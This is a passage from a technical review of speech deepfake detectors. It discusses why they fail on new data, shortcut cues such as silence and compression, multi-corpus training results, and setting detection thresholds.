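In the sound-effects study, the new generator caused nearly all the drop in performance, whereas in the speech experiments, changes to genuine speech also caused large drops. A plausible reason is that the sound-effects detectors were trained on five varied real collections, while most of the speech detectors were trained on the clean studio recordings of 2019 LA. Varied genuine training data may help detectors handle new real recordings without helping them handle new generators. However, the sound-effects study tested only one new generator and one new real collection, and either may be unusual.

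*Harder or Different?* (2024) examines whether detectors fail on new data because the data is intrinsically hard or because it differs from their training data. For detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, it reports that EER rises by 14 to 26 percentage points on 2021 DF and by 31 to 78 on In-the-Wild, and it attributes these increases to the difference from the training data. If so, the audio contains the information needed to detect these attacks, but the detectors learned to rely on other cues.

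### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a property that distinguishes the classes in the training data but is unrelated to synthesis. Shim and colleagues describe an experiment in which earlier researchers compressed only the genuine recordings as MP3, in both training and testing. The EER was 0%, but it exceeded 99% when the researchers compressed the spoofed test recordings instead, because the network had learned to accept MP3 files. A one-class loss would not prevent this, because the network could gather every MP3 file near the centre and satisfy both margins without learning anything about speech.

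Shim and colleagues found signs of a natural shortcut in 2019 LA by plotting the training loss of each class. The loss was much lower for genuine speech, even after allowing for class weights, although most of the training recordings are spoofed and a network would normally fit the larger class better. Genuine speech might be easier to learn, or the network might be recognising it by a shortcut.

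Three losses that emphasise hard examples raised the EER from 1.39% to between 1.45% and 1.67%, while one that emphasises easy examples lowered it to 1.35%. That improvement amounts to about three of the 7,355 genuine evaluation recordings, so a different random seed could easily reverse it.

Removing silence had a much clearer effect. A small AASIST model had an EER of 1.39% on the original recordings. The EER rose to 25.14% when the researchers removed silences from the test set alone, and to 18.65% when they removed them from both the training and test sets and retrained the model. Much of the model's apparent ability had depended on silence. A bona fide region learned from such data could be very compact and still include speech from any synthesiser that imitates the pauses.

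Noise in the training data can also create a shortcut. When Shim and colleagues added noise to only the genuine training recordings, the EER on the unaltered test set was 71.02%. The network had associated noise with genuine speech and clean audio with spoofing.

### Training on several corpora

Dao, Matrouf and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Multi-Corpus Training in SSL-Based Anti-Spoofing Models*, found that combining corpora does not always help, even though it should weaken shortcuts that exist in only one of them. They trained an XLS-R detector on different combinations of corpora and tested it on four sets, including parts of the 2021 data without non-speech segments. Some versions of the detector also used adversarial training to suppress information about the corpus.

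| Training corpora | In-the-Wild | ASVspoof 5 | 2021 LA, trimmed | 2021 DF, trimmed | Average EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 4.31% | 4.64% | 12.14% | 8.58% | 7.41% |
| 2019 LA | 2.67% | 12.68% | 9.33% | 7.27% | 7.98% |
| Both | 2.27% | 8.72% | 7.57% | 5.91% | 6.11% |
| Both, corpus suppressed | 2.04% | 7.97% | 5.22% | 4.29% | 4.88% |
| Both and Fake-or-Real | 2.33% | 8.36% | 6.80% | 4.44% | 5.48% |
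| All three, corpus suppressed | 1.86% | 7.95% | 5.40% | 3.58% | 4.69% |

Adding 2019 LA to the ASVspoof 5 training data lowered the average error but nearly doubled the error on ASVspoof 5. The embeddings formed clusters by corpus, which suggests that the network had learned a separate rule for each. Suppressing corpus information reduced the error on every test set but did not return the ASVspoof 5 error to its original 4.64%. Stronger suppression removed the visible clusters but raised the average error to 5.43%, perhaps because it also removed evidence of synthesis. In the twelve-corpus system of Liang and colleagues, suppression helped on some test sets and hurt on others.

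Dao and colleagues used In-the-Wild for validation, so their results on it are optimistic.

Huang, Mao and Qian (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, separately varied the number of source collections and the number of synthesisers in the training data, with three runs for each setting. A detector trained on an eighth of the data from each of eight sources did better than one trained on all the data from one source. More sources mainly lowered the EER, while more synthesisers mainly improved accuracy at a fixed threshold. Varied sources therefore seem to help with ranking, while varied synthesisers seem to help keep a threshold usable.

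Combining existing datasets lowered the average EER over ten test sets from 8.78% with two datasets to 3.29% with twelve. Sampling more evenly from sources and synthesisers lowered it to 2.34%. A balanced selection of 40 hours reached 3.43%, almost as good as using all 6,400 hours without balancing. *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets* (2026) also concludes that the variety of synthesis methods matters more than the amount of data.

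By contrast, Garg, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *Less is More for Synthetic Speech Detection in the Wild* that training on more vocoders, more speakers or augmented data did not reliably improve their detectors. Training on one carefully chosen vocoder with few speakers gave state-of-the-art results on In-the-Wild at the time, though someone building a detector may not know in advance which vocoder to choose. The two findings are compatible if extra data helps when it stops the detector from relying on a shortcut and harms when it introduces one.

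Berisha and colleagues doubt that more data can solve the problem, because the number of combinations of conditions grows so quickly. Five microphones, five rooms, five codecs and five synthesisers make 625 combinations, and a sixth synthesiser adds 125 more. This argument is strongest if a detector needs examples of every combination. If it can learn the effect of a codec separately from the traces of a synthesiser, it needs far fewer. The low average error of Huang and colleagues suggests that detectors can do this to some extent, since eight of the ten test sets came from outside the training data. But the error still ranged from 0.08% to 13.91% across the ten sets, and an attacker can choose the conditions in which a detector is weakest.

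### When transfer is plausible

Transfer to new attacks is most plausible when the genuine speech stays the same. Coletta and colleagues also trained their student on a single narrator and tested it on clones of her voice made by synthesis systems absent from its training. Without calibration, the EER was 0.0% on the Purdue clones, 2.4% on a second collection and 13.3% on a third. A system that protects one known speaker with a fixed recording setup works in similar conditions, but the detector may partly be recognising the recording setup, which an attacker could imitate.

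If the genuine speech will vary, the training data must include similar variation without linking it to one class. Adding noise to genuine test speech raised the EER of Shim and colleagues' small AASIST to 35.50%. When the model was trained with RawBoost, which distorts recordings of both classes, the EER rose to only 13.27%. In Hong and colleagues' Mandarin experiments, RawBoost lowered the EER on noisy speech from 16.24% to 2.55%.

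Detection also depends on a new synthesiser leaving traces that the detector can recognise, which a compact region does not guarantee. The WavLM model's EER on individual 2021 DF systems ranged from 10.70% to 51.74%, although it treated all of them as equally unknown. Developers can check this only by testing on whole synthesis systems held out of training, preferably recent ones, and looking at the worst results as well as the average.

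A low EER does not guarantee that a fixed threshold will work on new data, because the threshold at which the EER occurs can change with the test set. In one example from Kwok and colleagues, replacing one of the test subsets moved it from −3.78 to 1.95. A threshold can be set for a chosen false-alarm rate using labelled genuine recordings from the place of use, or approximately using unlabelled ones if spoofed speech is rare. That threshold is useful only if the detector still catches enough spoofed speech, and checking this requires spoofed recordings from the same conditions.
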